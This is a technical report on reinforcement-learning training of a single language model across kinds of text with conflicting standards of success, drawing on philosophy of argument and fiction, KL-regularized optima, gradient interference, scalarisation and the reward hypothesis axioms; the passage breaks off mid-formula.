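# Training one language model on kinds of text with conflicting standards of success

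## What makes standards of success differ between kinds of text?

Developers now train a single large language model to prove theorems, write programs, answer factual questions, argue a case and tell stories, and a good answer in one of these tasks can be a bad one in another. One false step invalidates a proof, but a story can be excellent even if nothing in it is true. In this report, a *standard* is what counts as success for a kind of text, including what counts as adequate support for a claim. A *kind of task* is a class of prompts that share a standard, such as mathematics or fiction, which researchers usually call a "domain".

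### How a model learns from scores

Training begins with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, training slightly adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the tokens that really came next more probable. The text includes textbooks, court opinions, source code, forum arguments and novels, and the objective is the same for all of it, so the next word of a fairy tale counts as much as the next word of an encyclopedia entry. Pretraining therefore favours a network that predicts how each kind of text usually continues, and it does not separately test whether any of the text is true.

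A pretrained language model is a *policy*, a rule that gives each possible answer to a prompt a probability. After pretraining, it gives probability to answers that vary widely in quality. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, each answer is scored, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The score is usually a *scalar reward*, a single number for the whole answer.

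In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, the standard of success enters only through the reward, and the rest of the calculation doesn't refer to truth, validity or style. As *Harmony in Diversity* (Yu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer gets a reward. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model writes four answers to an algebra problem and two are right, so the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right answers score +1 and the wrong ones −1. The update then makes the tokens of the right answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely, with a limit on how much one step can change the model.

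Standards of success differ because the *grader* differs, and there are three kinds of grader. A *verifier* checks an answer by rule, for instance by comparing a number with an answer key or running a program against tests, so it works only where a rule can decide whether the answer is right. A *reward model* is a second network that learns from comparisons. People, or another model, pick the better of two answers, and the network learns to score the preferred one higher. Reward models can also judge qualities such as tone or the charm of a story, but they learn whatever standard the judges had in mind, which may never have been written down. The third kind is a language model that scores the answer against a *rubric*, a list of criteria written out by the developer. A rubric puts the standard into words, but the score then depends heavily on how the grading model interprets those words.

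### Five kinds of text, one sentence

| Kind of text | What makes it correct | What counts as support |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | The conclusion follows necessarily from the axioms and assumptions | A chain of steps, none of which can lead from truth to falsehood |
| Program | It does what its specification requires on every permitted input | Passing tests; for some programs, a formal proof |
| Encyclopedia answer | Its statements are true of the world | Reliable sources that a reader could check |
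| Legal argument | The law in force, applied to the facts of the case, yields the conclusion | Statutes, precedents, testimony, exhibits |
| Short story | It succeeds by the conventions it sets up with its reader | None for invented events; ordinary evidence for the real places and events it relies on |

The sentence "the moon is made of glass" is an error in an encyclopedia answer but not necessarily in a short story. A proof may assume it and derive what follows. If a specification tells a program to print that exact sentence, printing a true one instead would be a mistake. A lawyer's report that a witness said it is correct if the witness did say it, whether or not the sentence is true.

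The right-hand column of the table mixes different relations between evidence and conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) distinguishes deduction, in which true premises guarantee the conclusion, from induction, which generalises from observed cases, and abduction, which infers what would best explain the facts. Classical mathematical proof is deductive. A program's tests give inductive support, since a thousand passes make the next pass likely without guaranteeing it. The encyclopedia's example of abduction is a prosecutor's closing speech, which argues that guilt is the most plausible explanation of the evidence, though the defendant may still be innocent. A grader that held prosecutors to the mathematician's standard would reject almost every conviction. It would be equally wrong to accept inductive support as mathematical proof. Computers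 have confirmed Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, for every case up to four billion billion, but no one has proved it.

### Toulmin on what varies between fields

Stephen Toulmin's *The Uses of Argument* (1958) is the best-known philosophical treatment of such differences. Someone who challenges a claim can ask "What have you got to go on?", and the arguer answers with facts, which Toulmin called *data*. The challenger can also ask "How do you get there?", and the arguer answers with a *warrant*, a general rule that permits inferring claims of that sort from data of that sort. For example, the datum that Harry was born in Bermuda supports the claim that he is a British subject, given the warrant that a man born in Bermuda will be a British subject. If the challenger doubts the warrant, the arguer must support it with what Toulmin called *backing*.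 Hitchcock and Verheij (2006) explain, in their *Introduction* to a collection of essays on Toulmin's model, that the kind of backing that is acceptable depends on the field. It may be a statute, a system of biological classification or census figures.

Some features of argument are the same in every field (*field-invariant*), and others vary between fields (*field-dependent*). The pattern of claim, data, warrant and backing is field-invariant. So is the force of words like "impossible", which are used to rule something out. The criteria for using such words depend on the field. A perpetual-motion machine is impossible because of the laws of physics, while an appeal after the deadline is impossible because of a rule of court.

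Critics have worried that this lets each field set its own standards. Bermejo-Luque (2004), in *Toulmin's Model of Argument and the Question of Relativism*, traces the worry to readers such as Willard, who treat fields as social groups whose conventions can't be justified further. She objects that on this reading nobody would have a reason to prefer psychology to astrology. She instead treats the warrant as the particular conditional "if this reason, then this claim". An argument in any field is good when its reason and that conditional are both true or highly plausible. Knowing the field helps people judge which propositions are true, as a physician can better judge a claim about mutations, but fields don't have their own rules of reasoning. The argumentation theorist Godden goes further and would drop fields from the theory of evaluation altogether. James Freeman, a contributor introduced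 by Hitchcock and Verheij, would instead sort warrants by how people establish that they are reliable: a priori, empirically, through institutions or by evaluation.

If Bermejo-Luque is right, proofs and legal briefs exercise much the same skill on different facts, and one might hope that training on one would help a lot with the other. If the standards themselves differ fundamentally, less would transfer. Philosophy cannot settle how a network will represent these standards. But on either view a grader needs different checks for proofs and briefs, because nobody in the dispute thinks that census data can support a theorem.

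### Searle on fiction as pretended assertion

Toulmin's scheme applies to text that makes claims, and most sentences in a story do not seem to make any. In *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse*, Searle (1975) compared a news report by Eileen Shanahan in the *New York Times* with the opening of a novel by Iris Murdoch, in which a lieutenant potters in a Dublin garden in 1916. Shanahan makes assertions, so she must stand by their truth, be able to give evidence for them, believe them, and avoid telling readers what they all plainly know. Murdoch has none of these obligations. She has made no mistake if no such lieutenant ever lived, and asking for her sources would miss the point. Searle argues that a novelist *pretends* to assert, without intending to deceive, under conventions that suspend the usual rules connecting words to the world. The words keep their ordinary meanings, as "red"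 does in "Little Red Riding Hood".

Searle argued that no property of a text marks it as fiction, because a novelist writes sentences that a reporter could also have written. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019) reaches much the same conclusion about style. Novels can mimic footnotes and indexes, and Hemingway's early journalism used free indirect discourse, the rendering of a character's thoughts in third-person narration, which some theorists had thought was peculiar to fiction. A grader that sees only the answer may therefore be unable to tell which standard applies.

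Searle proposed identifying an author's commitments by asking what would count as a mistake. Conan Doyle has made a mistake if Sherlock Holmes walks from Baker Street to Paddington Station by a geographically impossible route, but not merely because Dr Watson never existed. Individual sentences in fiction can therefore carry factual commitments, and the extent of these commitments varies with the genre. A journey between planets in a microsecond is acceptable in science fiction but would be a mistake in a Holmes story.

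The pretence account has well-known gaps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people also pretend to assert when they mimic someone or speak ironically, and neither is fiction. Searle himself conceded that the first sentence of *Anna Karenina* is a serious assertion, so his account can at best classify passages rather than whole works. Kendall Walton's rival account counts a text as fiction if its function is to have readers make believe that its content is true. Walton's account is probably easier to apply to a language model, because a request for a bedtime story already gives the text its function, whether or not the model can intend or pretend anything.

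### Three cases that need different remedies

The simplest case is *different standards for different prompts*. One user asks for a proof and another for a story, and no single answer has to satisfy both. Yu and colleagues write the training objective for this case as a weighted sum over kinds of task:

J(θ) = Σ α_d · E[R_d(p, y)]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, d for a kind of task, α_d for the share of training prompts that belong to it, p for a prompt, y for the model's answer and E for an average over prompts and answers. R_d is the verifier for that kind of task, which might return exact-answer correctness for mathematics, a pass rate for code, or a success score for the use of software tools. The prompt's kind determines the verifier, so much of the remedy is labelling prompts properly and sending each answer to the right verifier. But all the kinds of task share one set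 of parameters, so an update for one can help or hurt another. The harm is called *interference*, and the remedies for it concern the mixture and order of training.

Grading is harder when two standards apply to the same answer. Suppose a user asks for a historically accurate monologue by an invented survivor of the *Titanic*. The date of the sinking needs evidence, but the survivor's name and terror do not. One could apply Searle's test to each of these sentence by sentence without conflict, but the two standards can also conflict. Some real survivors testified in 1912 that the ship went down in one piece, but the wreck, found in 1985, lay in two main parts. A monologue whose speaker swears that the ship sank whole is convincing as a voice from 1912 but wrong about the ship. Sending the prompt to the right grader does not help, because both standards apply to the text. Someone has to decide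 how much accuracy to give up for a better voice, or set a minimum of accuracy that every monologue must meet.

In the remaining case, neither the grader nor the model can see the standard. For example, a hundred people might compare two answers to the prompt "Tell me about the moon", a fairy tale and an encyclopedia entry. Fifty have a child's bedtime in mind and choose the tale, and fifty have homework in mind and choose the entry. The data include their choices but not their purposes, which are a *hidden context*. A reward model trained on these data does best by scoring the two answers equally, although no judge was indifferent between them. If the split were seventy to thirty in favour of the tale, the reward model would favour the tale for everyone, including the thirty with homework in mind. The model that writes the answer may also lack this context, because the prompt may not show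 whether a parent or a pupil is asking.

This case can be resolved only with more information. The people who collect the comparisons can record why each judge made their choice. The model can ask the user which standard applies or rely on a *cue*, which is anything in its input that indicates the standard, such as an instruction based on the developer's published specification of how the model should behave. Weighing the two standards against each other makes sense for the *Titanic* monologue but would do harm here. A developer who mistook the split among the judges for a trade-off might train the model to write half a fairy tale and half an encyclopedia entry, which none of the hundred judges had asked for.

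## Can one reward apply a different standard to each prompt?

Yes, because the reward depends on the prompt as well as on the answer. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) uses the usual notation, in which the reward is a function of both. With p for the prompt and y for the answer, a developer could define it like this:

r(p, y) = the factual accuracy of y, if p asks for information
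r(p, y) = the quality of y as a story, if p asks for a story

The sentence "The moon is made of glass" might then earn 0 after one prompt and contribute to a score of 0.9 after another. The grader returns a single number each time, using different rules. Schools similarly give one mark for a French essay and one for an algebra test.

GRPO allows the reward to apply a different standard to each prompt, because the standard enters the algorithm only through the reward. The same is true of its predecessors. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that the main policy-gradient methods, from REINFORCE in 1992 to GRPO, all maximise the expected reward.

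Developers already train models with a different standard for each prompt. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a report on a mid-sized model, describes reinforcement learning on a mix of coding, mathematics, knowledge and instruction-following prompts, all with verifiable rewards. *RLAR* (2026) describes a system that sends each query to the reward model that suits it best. This routing reached 90.44% accuracy, compared with 87.19% for the best existing reward model.

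### Why separate prompts keep their standards apart

Written out for a policy π, the weighted sum over kinds of task introduced above is

J(π) = Σ_d α_d Σ_p μ_d(p) Σ_y π(y|p) · R_d(p, y)

The weights α_d are as before, μ_d(p) is how often prompt p comes up within task kind d, and the innermost sum is the policy's average reward on p.

We assume that every prompt belongs to exactly one kind of task and that the policy can treat each prompt separately. Such a policy is like a table with a row of answer probabilities for each prompt, where changing one row doesn't affect the others.

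Under these assumptions, a policy π that maximises J is also the best possible policy for each kind of task. Suppose some other policy σ earned more than π on story prompts. Since no prompt is both a story prompt and something else, we could build a third policy that copies σ's rows for story prompts and π's rows for everything else. This policy would earn the same as π on proofs and programs and more on stories, so its total would be higher by α_story times the improvement. That contradicts the assumption that π maximises J. Conversely, a policy that is best for every kind of task maximises J, because it makes every term of the sum as large as it can be.

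The weights affect only the size of the gain in J, so any positive weights give the same optimal policy. If 99% of the prompts ask for proofs and 1% for stories, the optimal policy still writes the stories that the story grader scores highest. With a weight of zero, J would not depend on the stories. The optimal policy also stays the same if the story grader marks out of ten and the proof grader out of one.

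### What the penalty for drifting changes

The last point stops being true once training includes a common safeguard, a penalty that keeps the policy near a *reference model*, usually the model as it stood when reinforcement learning began. Without the penalty, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, the objective makes no reference to the original model, which opens the door to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of abilities that the model already had. With it, the policy maximises for each prompt

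E[r(p, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|p)/π_ref(y|p)) over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to answers, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on answers that the reference model rarely gives. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

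Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives the optimum in a few lines. The probabilities of all the answers must add up to one, so Fan adds a Lagrange multiplier λ for that constraint, differentiates with respect to the probability of each answer, and sets the result to zero:

r(p, y) − β · (log[π(y|p) / π_ref(y|p)] + 1) − λ = 0

Solving for π gives

π*(y|p) = π_ref(y|p) · exp(r(p, y)/β) / Z(p)

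where Z(p) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The optimal policy takes the reference model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. There is only one such optimum, because the penalty makes the objective strictly concave. The derivation requires β to be positive, and an answer that the reference model would never give stays at zero however well it might score. The formula is older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to work in control theory by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007), which language-model researchers largely rediscovered.

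The standards stay separate when the penalty is added. The formula for one prompt contains no reward from any other prompt, and the share of prompts from each kind drops out as before because it multiplies the reward and the penalty alike. The scale of the reward does affect the result, however, because multiplying the story scores by ten does not change the penalty.

For two answers a and b to the same prompt, Z(p) cancels and the odds are

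π*(a|p) / π*(b|p) = [π_ref(a|p) / π_ref(b|p)] · exp((r(p, a) − r(p, b))/β)

Suppose the reference model gives each of two answers a probability of 50%, β is 0.5, and the better answer's reward is 1 higher than the other's. The odds in favor of the better answer are then exp(2), or about 7.4 to 1, so its probability is about 88%. If its reward is only 0.1 higher, the odds are exp(0.2), or about 1.2 to 1, and its probability is about 55%. The table gives the better answer's probability for other values of β.

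| Penalty β | Reward gap of 1 | Reward gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 55% |
| 0.04 | over 99.99% | 92% |

A β of 0.5 makes the arithmetic easy but is high in practice. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) mentions 0.04 as a common value for training with verifiable rewards and treats 1 as a stress test.

Imagine, then, that a verifier gives working programs 1 and broken ones 0, while a reward model gives a good story only 0.1 more than a dull one. With β at 0.5, the same training run enforces the standard for programs firmly and the standard for stories hardly at all. It doesn't replace the story standard with the programming one, since the good story is still the more probable of the two. The developer could multiply the story scores by ten or divide β by ten for story prompts, and the optimum would be the same. *Potential emergence in LLM agents*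 (2026) gives the reward scale and the penalty separate symbols, but only their ratio affects the optimum. (GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation removes much of the difference in scale before the update, with side effects of its own.)

The optimum also depends on how likely the reference model is to give each answer. If it gives the better answer only 1% of the time, a reward gap of 1 at β = 0.5 raises that to just 7%. GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that when two answers earn the same reward, the optimum keeps the reference model's ratio between them, whatever the value of β. So if a verifier gives every valid proof a 1, the optimum does not favour elegant proofs over clumsy ones any more than the reference model did.

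All of this describes the optimum of the objective, but Fan notes that practical algorithms such as GRPO optimise approximations to the objective and may not reach that optimum exactly.

### Where real training departs from the proof

Neither assumption of the proof holds in real training, because networks share parameters between prompts and some prompts belong to two kinds of task. The proof also implicitly assumes that there is enough data to find the optimum and that the grader applies the right standard to each prompt, and these assumptions fail in real training too.

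Shared parameters are probably the most familiar problem. In an extreme case, a model has a single adjustable number s, the probability that it invents a detail, which is the same for every prompt. Encyclopedia answers earn 1 − s on average and stories earn s. If 60% of the prompts ask for encyclopedia answers, the total is 0.6(1 − s) + 0.4s, or 0.6 − 0.2s, which is highest when s is zero, so the model never invents anything, even in a story. If only 40% of the prompts ask for encyclopedia answers, the optimum is s = 1 and the model always invents. The share of each kind of prompt, which made no difference in the proof, now determines which standard the model follows. The reward function still applies a separate rule to each kind of prompt, but the model can't follow both rules because its behavior can't vary with the prompt.

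A large network can respond to the prompt, so its case is much milder, but its prompts still affect one another. Yu and colleagues write the change in the loss on prompt p after one small training step as approximately

−η · (w_p ‖g_p‖² + Σ_{p'≠p} w_p' · g_p·g_p')

where η is the step size, g_p is the gradient for prompt p (the direction in parameter space that increases its loss fastest) and w_p is its weight in the batch. In the imaginary table, different prompts have different rows, so every product g_p·g_p' is zero and only the prompt's own term remains. In a network the products are generally not zero. A positive one means that training on p' also helps with p, and a negative one means that it hurts. In Yu and colleagues' diagnostics on five kinds of task, the products nearly cancelled in total, although the positive and negative parts were each sizable. A total near zero is therefore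 poor evidence that the tasks leave each other alone.

The size of the gradients matters as well as their direction. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train models of 3 and 7 billion parameters on equal proportions of programming, a number puzzle, competition mathematics and questions about financial tables. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the squared gradient for programming was up to 15 times that for mathematics, though programming was among the tasks that improved least. In a separate run on three mathematical datasets, the squared gradient for simple arithmetic was up to 33 times that for the others, which is like training arithmetic at 5.7 times their learning rate. GRPO had already normalised the rewards in these runs, so putting the graders on a common scale does not by itself give each task equal influence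 on the update.

Early findings differ on how much harm results. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) reports that tasks with verifiable rewards interfere little with one another. In *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small model became substantially worse at mathematics during chat training without a penalty.

Limited data is a problem even for a single kind of task. The proof compares averages over all prompts and answers, but a training run samples only a small fraction of either. If the current policy gives the best answer to a prompt 1% of the time and writes eight answers, there is a 92% chance that the best answer is not among them, in which case no update can reward it directly. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* supports this with 910 training runs under thirteen recipes. Under every recipe, the number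 of successful groups of answers predicted the outcome better than the number of problems or attempts did. For prompts that never come up in training, the objective does not determine the model's behaviour, which depends on how the model generalises.

The proof also assumes that R_d applies the standard of kind d. A reward model might instead score how an answer looks and largely ignore what the prompt asked for. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested this by deleting the question from the input of reward models for mathematics. The scores changed little. When one of these reward models chose the best of 16 solutions, the average accuracy over four test sets was 66.5% with the question and 66.1% without it. Replacing the numbers in the question with random ones changed the scores more than deleting it did, which suggests that the reward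 model mostly checked whether the question and the solution fitted together. Such a reward model may be tolerable in mathematics, where a worked solution usually shows what problem it solves. It would be much worse for a paragraph about a glass moon, because the reward model can't tell from the paragraph alone whether the prompt asked for a story.

Newer reward models make some use of the prompt. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) replaced each prompt with one fixed instruction and compared the average score for each prompt with the average human rating. The correlation fell from between 0.40 and 0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15. But this experiment tested how graders rate answers to one prompt against answers to another, whereas Xu and colleagues' selection test concerned the choice among answers to the same prompt. Neither tested whether a grader switches standards when the prompt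 changes from a homework question to a bedtime request.

### One prompt, two kinds of task

The remaining assumption fails for the earlier prompt "Tell me about the moon", because the user could want a bedtime story or homework help. In the proof, we copied the best story-writing row for story prompts and the best factual row for the rest, but this prompt has only one row in the table, so we cannot copy both.

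Let q be the share of users who want a story, and suppose the possible answers score as follows.

| Answer | Score as a story | Score as homework help | Average at q = 0.5 | Average at q = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairy tale | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Encyclopedia entry | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Mixture of the two | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

When the users are evenly split, the mixture has the highest average, although it is nobody's first choice. When they are split seventy to thirty, the fairy tale has the highest average. The weights therefore matter here too, even for a policy with unlimited freedom and data.

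The penalty doesn't make the policy divide its answers in proportion to what users want either. Suppose the mixture is left out, the reference model gives the tale and the entry 50% each, and q = 0.7. The gap in average reward is then 0.4. At β = 0.5 the optimal policy tells the tale 69% of the time, which is close to the 70% of users who want it, but only by coincidence. At β = 0.04 it gives the encyclopedia entry about once in 22,000 answers, though 30% of users want it.

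Adding "for my daughter's bedtime" to the prompt makes it a different prompt with its own row, and the proof applies again. No such addition would help with the *Titanic* monologue, because the user wants both accuracy and a convincing voice. According to the reward hypothesis, maximising a scalar reward, a single number, can express any goal, including a combination like this one.

### Does a scalar collapse different standards?

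A reward can give each answer a single number and still apply a different standard to each prompt. When the prompt shows which standard applies and the policy can respond to it, the policy that maximizes the reward is also optimal under every standard. The objection that a scalar reward "collapses different standards" is right that a policy has to compromise when one prompt carries two standards, and that the number doesn't record which standard produced it. A proof and a story that both score 0.8 aren't necessarily equally good.

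Training that compares answers only within a prompt doesn't need scores to be comparable across prompts. Adding 5 to every score for one prompt multiplies all the numerators in the formula for π* by the same factor, which Z(p) cancels. Training a reward model on pairs of answers to the same prompt doesn't determine this constant, because the training depends only on differences between scores. But developers also use reward models to filter data, keeping the best-scoring answers from a pool that covers many prompts, and then the constant can determine which answers they keep.

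Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured how much differences in score level between prompts affect which answers are selected. They had six reward models each keep 30% of a pool of answers to 378 prompts, then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the model's average score for other answers to the same prompt. The ranking within every prompt stayed the same, but between 23% and 50% of the selected answers changed, and the average helpfulness of the selection fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The original score levels evidently carried some useful information. All the answers in that test shared one human scale of helpfulness. Proofs and stories have no such common scale, so a developer who filters a mixed pool of them by raw score may keep mostly proofs simply because the proof grader gives higher scores.

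## What is lost when two standards for one answer are added up?

A grader can score the accuracy and the voice of the *Titanic* monologue separately and keep the scores apart as a *reward vector*, but GRPO needs one number for each answer. Researchers call the step from the vector to the number *scalarisation*, and the usual method is a weighted sum. Suppose the model can write three monologues:

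| Monologue | Accuracy | Voice | Weighted sum, with weight w on accuracy | Lower of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: every fact right, reads like a timetable | 1 | 0 | w | 0 |
| B: gripping, but wrong about the ship | 0 | 1 | 1 − w | 0 |
| C: fairly accurate and fairly convincing | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

For any w between 0 and 1, either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so A or B always has a higher weighted sum than C. A museum that can use neither a lifeless monologue nor a false one would want C, but no weights select it. Rewarding each monologue by the lower of its two scores does select C. That reward is still a single number, so the problem comes from adding the scores, and a developer can avoid it without giving up scalar rewards.

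Using the lower of the two scores makes sense only if 0.45 for accuracy is about as good as 0.45 for voice, so the two graders need comparable scales. It also ignores any improvement in whichever quality scored higher, so a monologue scoring 0.45 and 0.9 would earn no more than C.

### Answers that no weighting selects

The standard vocabulary for such cases comes from multi-objective optimisation, and *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines it for language models. One option *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. An option that nothing dominates is *Pareto optimal*, and all such options form the *Pareto front*. A, B and C are all on the front, but a monologue scoring 0.4 on both standards would not be, because C dominates it.

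A sum with positive weights never selects a dominated answer, since the answer that dominates it has a higher sum. But some answers on the front don't maximise any weighted sum. On a graph with accuracy on one axis and voice on the other, the straight line from A to B passes through (0.5, 0.5), and C lies just inside it, in a dent in the front. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) points out that no linear weighting favours a solution in such a dent. The mixture of fairy tale and encyclopedia entry in the previous section scored 0.6 on both standards, which put it outside the line, and an even weighting did select it. So whether a weighted sum selects a compromise depends on how good the available compromises are.

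The penalty for drifting from the reference model softens this result. If the reference model gives the three monologues equal probability and w is 0.5, the optimal policy still writes C about 31% of the time at β = 0.5 and 12% at β = 0.04. However, C is never the most likely of the three.

The dent disappears if the standards apply to averages over many answers. A policy that writes A half the time and B half the time averages 0.5 on both standards, which beats C on both. By mixing answers, a policy can reach any point on the line between them, so every point on the front for averages maximises some weighted sum. But each museum visitor hears only one monologue, and this policy gives half of them a timetable and the other half a falsehood. For the policy that alternates between A and B,

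E[min(r₁, r₂)] = 0, but min(E[r₁], E[r₂]) = 0.5

where r₁ is the accuracy score, r₂ the voice score and E an average over answers. The expression on the left judges each answer separately and is the average of an ordinary scalar reward. The one on the right judges the policy as a whole, and a grader cannot compute it by scoring one answer at a time.

### Strict priority

A developer may not want to trade accuracy for voice at all. The instruction "make no unsupported claim, and then be as vivid as possible" puts the standards in strict order. Such an order is called *lexicographic*, because dictionaries likewise compare the second letters of two words only if the first letters match. Let r₁ now be 1 if the answer contains no unsupported claim and 0 otherwise, and let r₂ measure vividness from 0 to 1. The developer might try

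r = 100 r₁ + r₂

This ranks finished answers correctly. Every supported answer scores at least 100 and every other answer at most 1, so vividness decides only between answers that are equal on the first standard. Any weight above 1 would give the same ranking.

The formula fails to give the first standard strict priority when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the model can either search for a source, with a 0.5% chance of producing a supported but dull answer and otherwise earning nothing, or write a vivid answer that is certainly unsupported. The search earns 100 × 0.005 = 0.5 on average and the vivid answer earns 1, so the reward favours the vivid answer. Strict priority would favour the search, because some chance of meeting the first standard is better than none. Raising the weight from 100 to a million doesn't fix this, since a one-in-two-million chance of a supported answer would still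 earn only 0.5 on average. For any finite weight W, a chance of support smaller than 1/W earns less on average than a vivid answer that is certainly unsupported.

This may not be a defect. Anyone who followed the strict rule would give up all vividness for the slightest improvement in the odds of avoiding an unsupported claim, and few users would want that. A large finite weight may be closer to what the developer meant, provided the developer chooses it with realistic probabilities in mind.

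If r₁ comes in degrees, such as the share of claims that have support, the formula can also misrank finished answers. A dull answer with 90.5% of its claims supported scores 90.5, while a fully vivid one with 90% supported scores 91. Vamplew and colleagues note more generally that no scalar can represent a lexicographic order, which is true if the first standard varies continuously. Each level of support would need its own interval of numbers, from the dullest answer to the most vivid, and no two intervals could overlap. Each interval would therefore contain a different fraction, but a continuous scale has more levels than there are fractions. Actual graders round their scores, though, and if r₁ moves in steps of 0.01, any weight above 100 ranks finished answers correctly.

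### Standards that no one can rank

Weighting the standards also assumes that there is an exchange rate between them. Philosophers who doubt this often rely on the small-improvement argument. Suppose an editor compares an accurate but flat monologue with a vivid but less accurate one and prefers neither. If the editor considered them equally good, correcting one more date in the flat monologue should make it the better of the two. But the editor may still prefer neither, while agreeing that the correction improved the flat one. In that case the original monologues were not equally good but *incomparable*, or at least related in some way other than better, worse or equal.

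Suppose an editor has no preference between a flat monologue and a vivid one, and still has none after a correction improves the flat one. A single score per monologue cannot represent these judgments. If the two originals have the same score and the correction raises the flat one's score, the corrected version must score higher than the vivid one. Some philosophers reply that the editor is merely unsure which monologue is better, or that "better" is vague in such cases. In either case, a reward model fitted to the editor's choices still scores the corrected version slightly higher, though the editor doesn't prefer it.

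A range of weights can reproduce the pattern. Suppose the flat monologue scores 0.8 for accuracy and 0.3 for voice, the vivid one scores 0.3 and 0.8, and correcting the flat one raises its accuracy to 0.85. The corrected version beats the vivid one only if the weight on accuracy is above about 0.48. If the editor accepts every weight from 0.3 to 0.7 as reasonable and calls an answer better only when it scores higher under all of them, neither the original nor the corrected monologue is better than the vivid one. The corrected version still beats the original under all of these weights. The drawback is that training gets no direction from pairs whose ranking changes within that range.

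A more specific prompt resolves some of these cases. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) quotes the philosopher Ruth Chang's remark that a stick cannot simply be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect, such as mass or length. Similarly, an editor who can't rank two monologues in general might easily rank them as scripts for a children's audio guide.

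### Can a single reward express every goal?

These examples bear on a long-running dispute in reinforcement learning. In "Reward is Enough" (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities all serve to maximise a scalar reward. They said such a reward could represent weighted combinations of objectives, and they regarded multi-objective learning as a solution for special cases. Sutton's older reward hypothesis, mentioned in the previous section, is about goals rather than intelligence, and refers to the expected sum of the rewards an agent receives over time.

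Vamplew and colleagues replied that scalars are the special case, because a scalar is a vector with one component. They also argued that an agent that sees the separate rewards can adapt quickly when its priorities change, but one that sees only their sum has no basis for doing so. Their examples included language, where a speaker may want to persuade a listener without losing the listener's trust. Their point about dents in the Pareto front is an objection to weighted sums but not to all scalars, as the lower-score reward shows. Lexicographic order is a problem for scalars in general, but only when the standards vary continuously or the choice is between uncertain outcomes.

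#### The axioms behind a scalar reward

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what a goal must be like for the hypothesis to hold. They describe a goal as a preference between lotteries, which are probability distributions over finite histories of what an agent observes and does. Four of their axioms come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. For all lotteries X, Y and Z:

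- *Completeness*: X is at least as good as Y, or Y is at least as good as X, or both.
- *Transitivity*: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- *Independence*: for every probability p strictly between 0 and 1, X is at least as good as Y if and only if pX + (1 − p)Z is at least as good as pY + (1 − p)Z.
- *Continuity*: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then for some p from 0 to 1, pX + (1 − p)Z is exactly as good as Y.

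Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem states that a preference satisfies these four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks all lotteries as the preference does. The function is unique up to adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number.

This theorem applies to single answers. If a history is one prompt and one complete answer, the utility function is a scalar reward for the answer. Monologues that can't be compared violate completeness. Giving support strict priority over vividness violates continuity. A supported, dull answer is then worse than a supported, vivid one, but better than any gamble that risks an unsupported answer for a chance at the vivid one, however small the risk. No probability p makes the gamble exactly as good as the dull answer.

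Judging a policy by the lower of its average scores violates independence. By that rule C is better than A, since 0.45 is more than 0. But mixing each of them half and half with B reverses the ranking. The mixture of A and B averages 0.5 on both standards, while the mixture of C and B averages 0.225 for accuracy and 0.725 for voice, so the mixture containing A ranks higher. Rewarding each answer by its own lower score violates none of the axioms.

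Bowling and colleagues find the same kind of reversal in goals with constraints. Suppose a developer wants the most vivid policy with at least 90% of its answers supported. Policy P is supported 85% of the time and scores 0.9 for vividness, and policy Q is supported 90% of the time and scores 0.5, so the developer prefers Q. If the developer mixes each half and half with a policy that is always supported and scores 0.2, both mixtures meet the constraint, and the developer prefers the one with P because it is more vivid. The theorem doesn't settle whether the developer's goal is irrational or independence is too strong a requirement for goals about averages.

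The fifth axiom concerns sequences of steps. *Temporal γ-indifference* assigns each step t a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 and requires the following two lotteries to be exactly as good as each other, where t·X means X with the step t placed in front:

(t·X with probability 1/(1+γ(t)), Y with probability γ(t)/(1+γ(t)))
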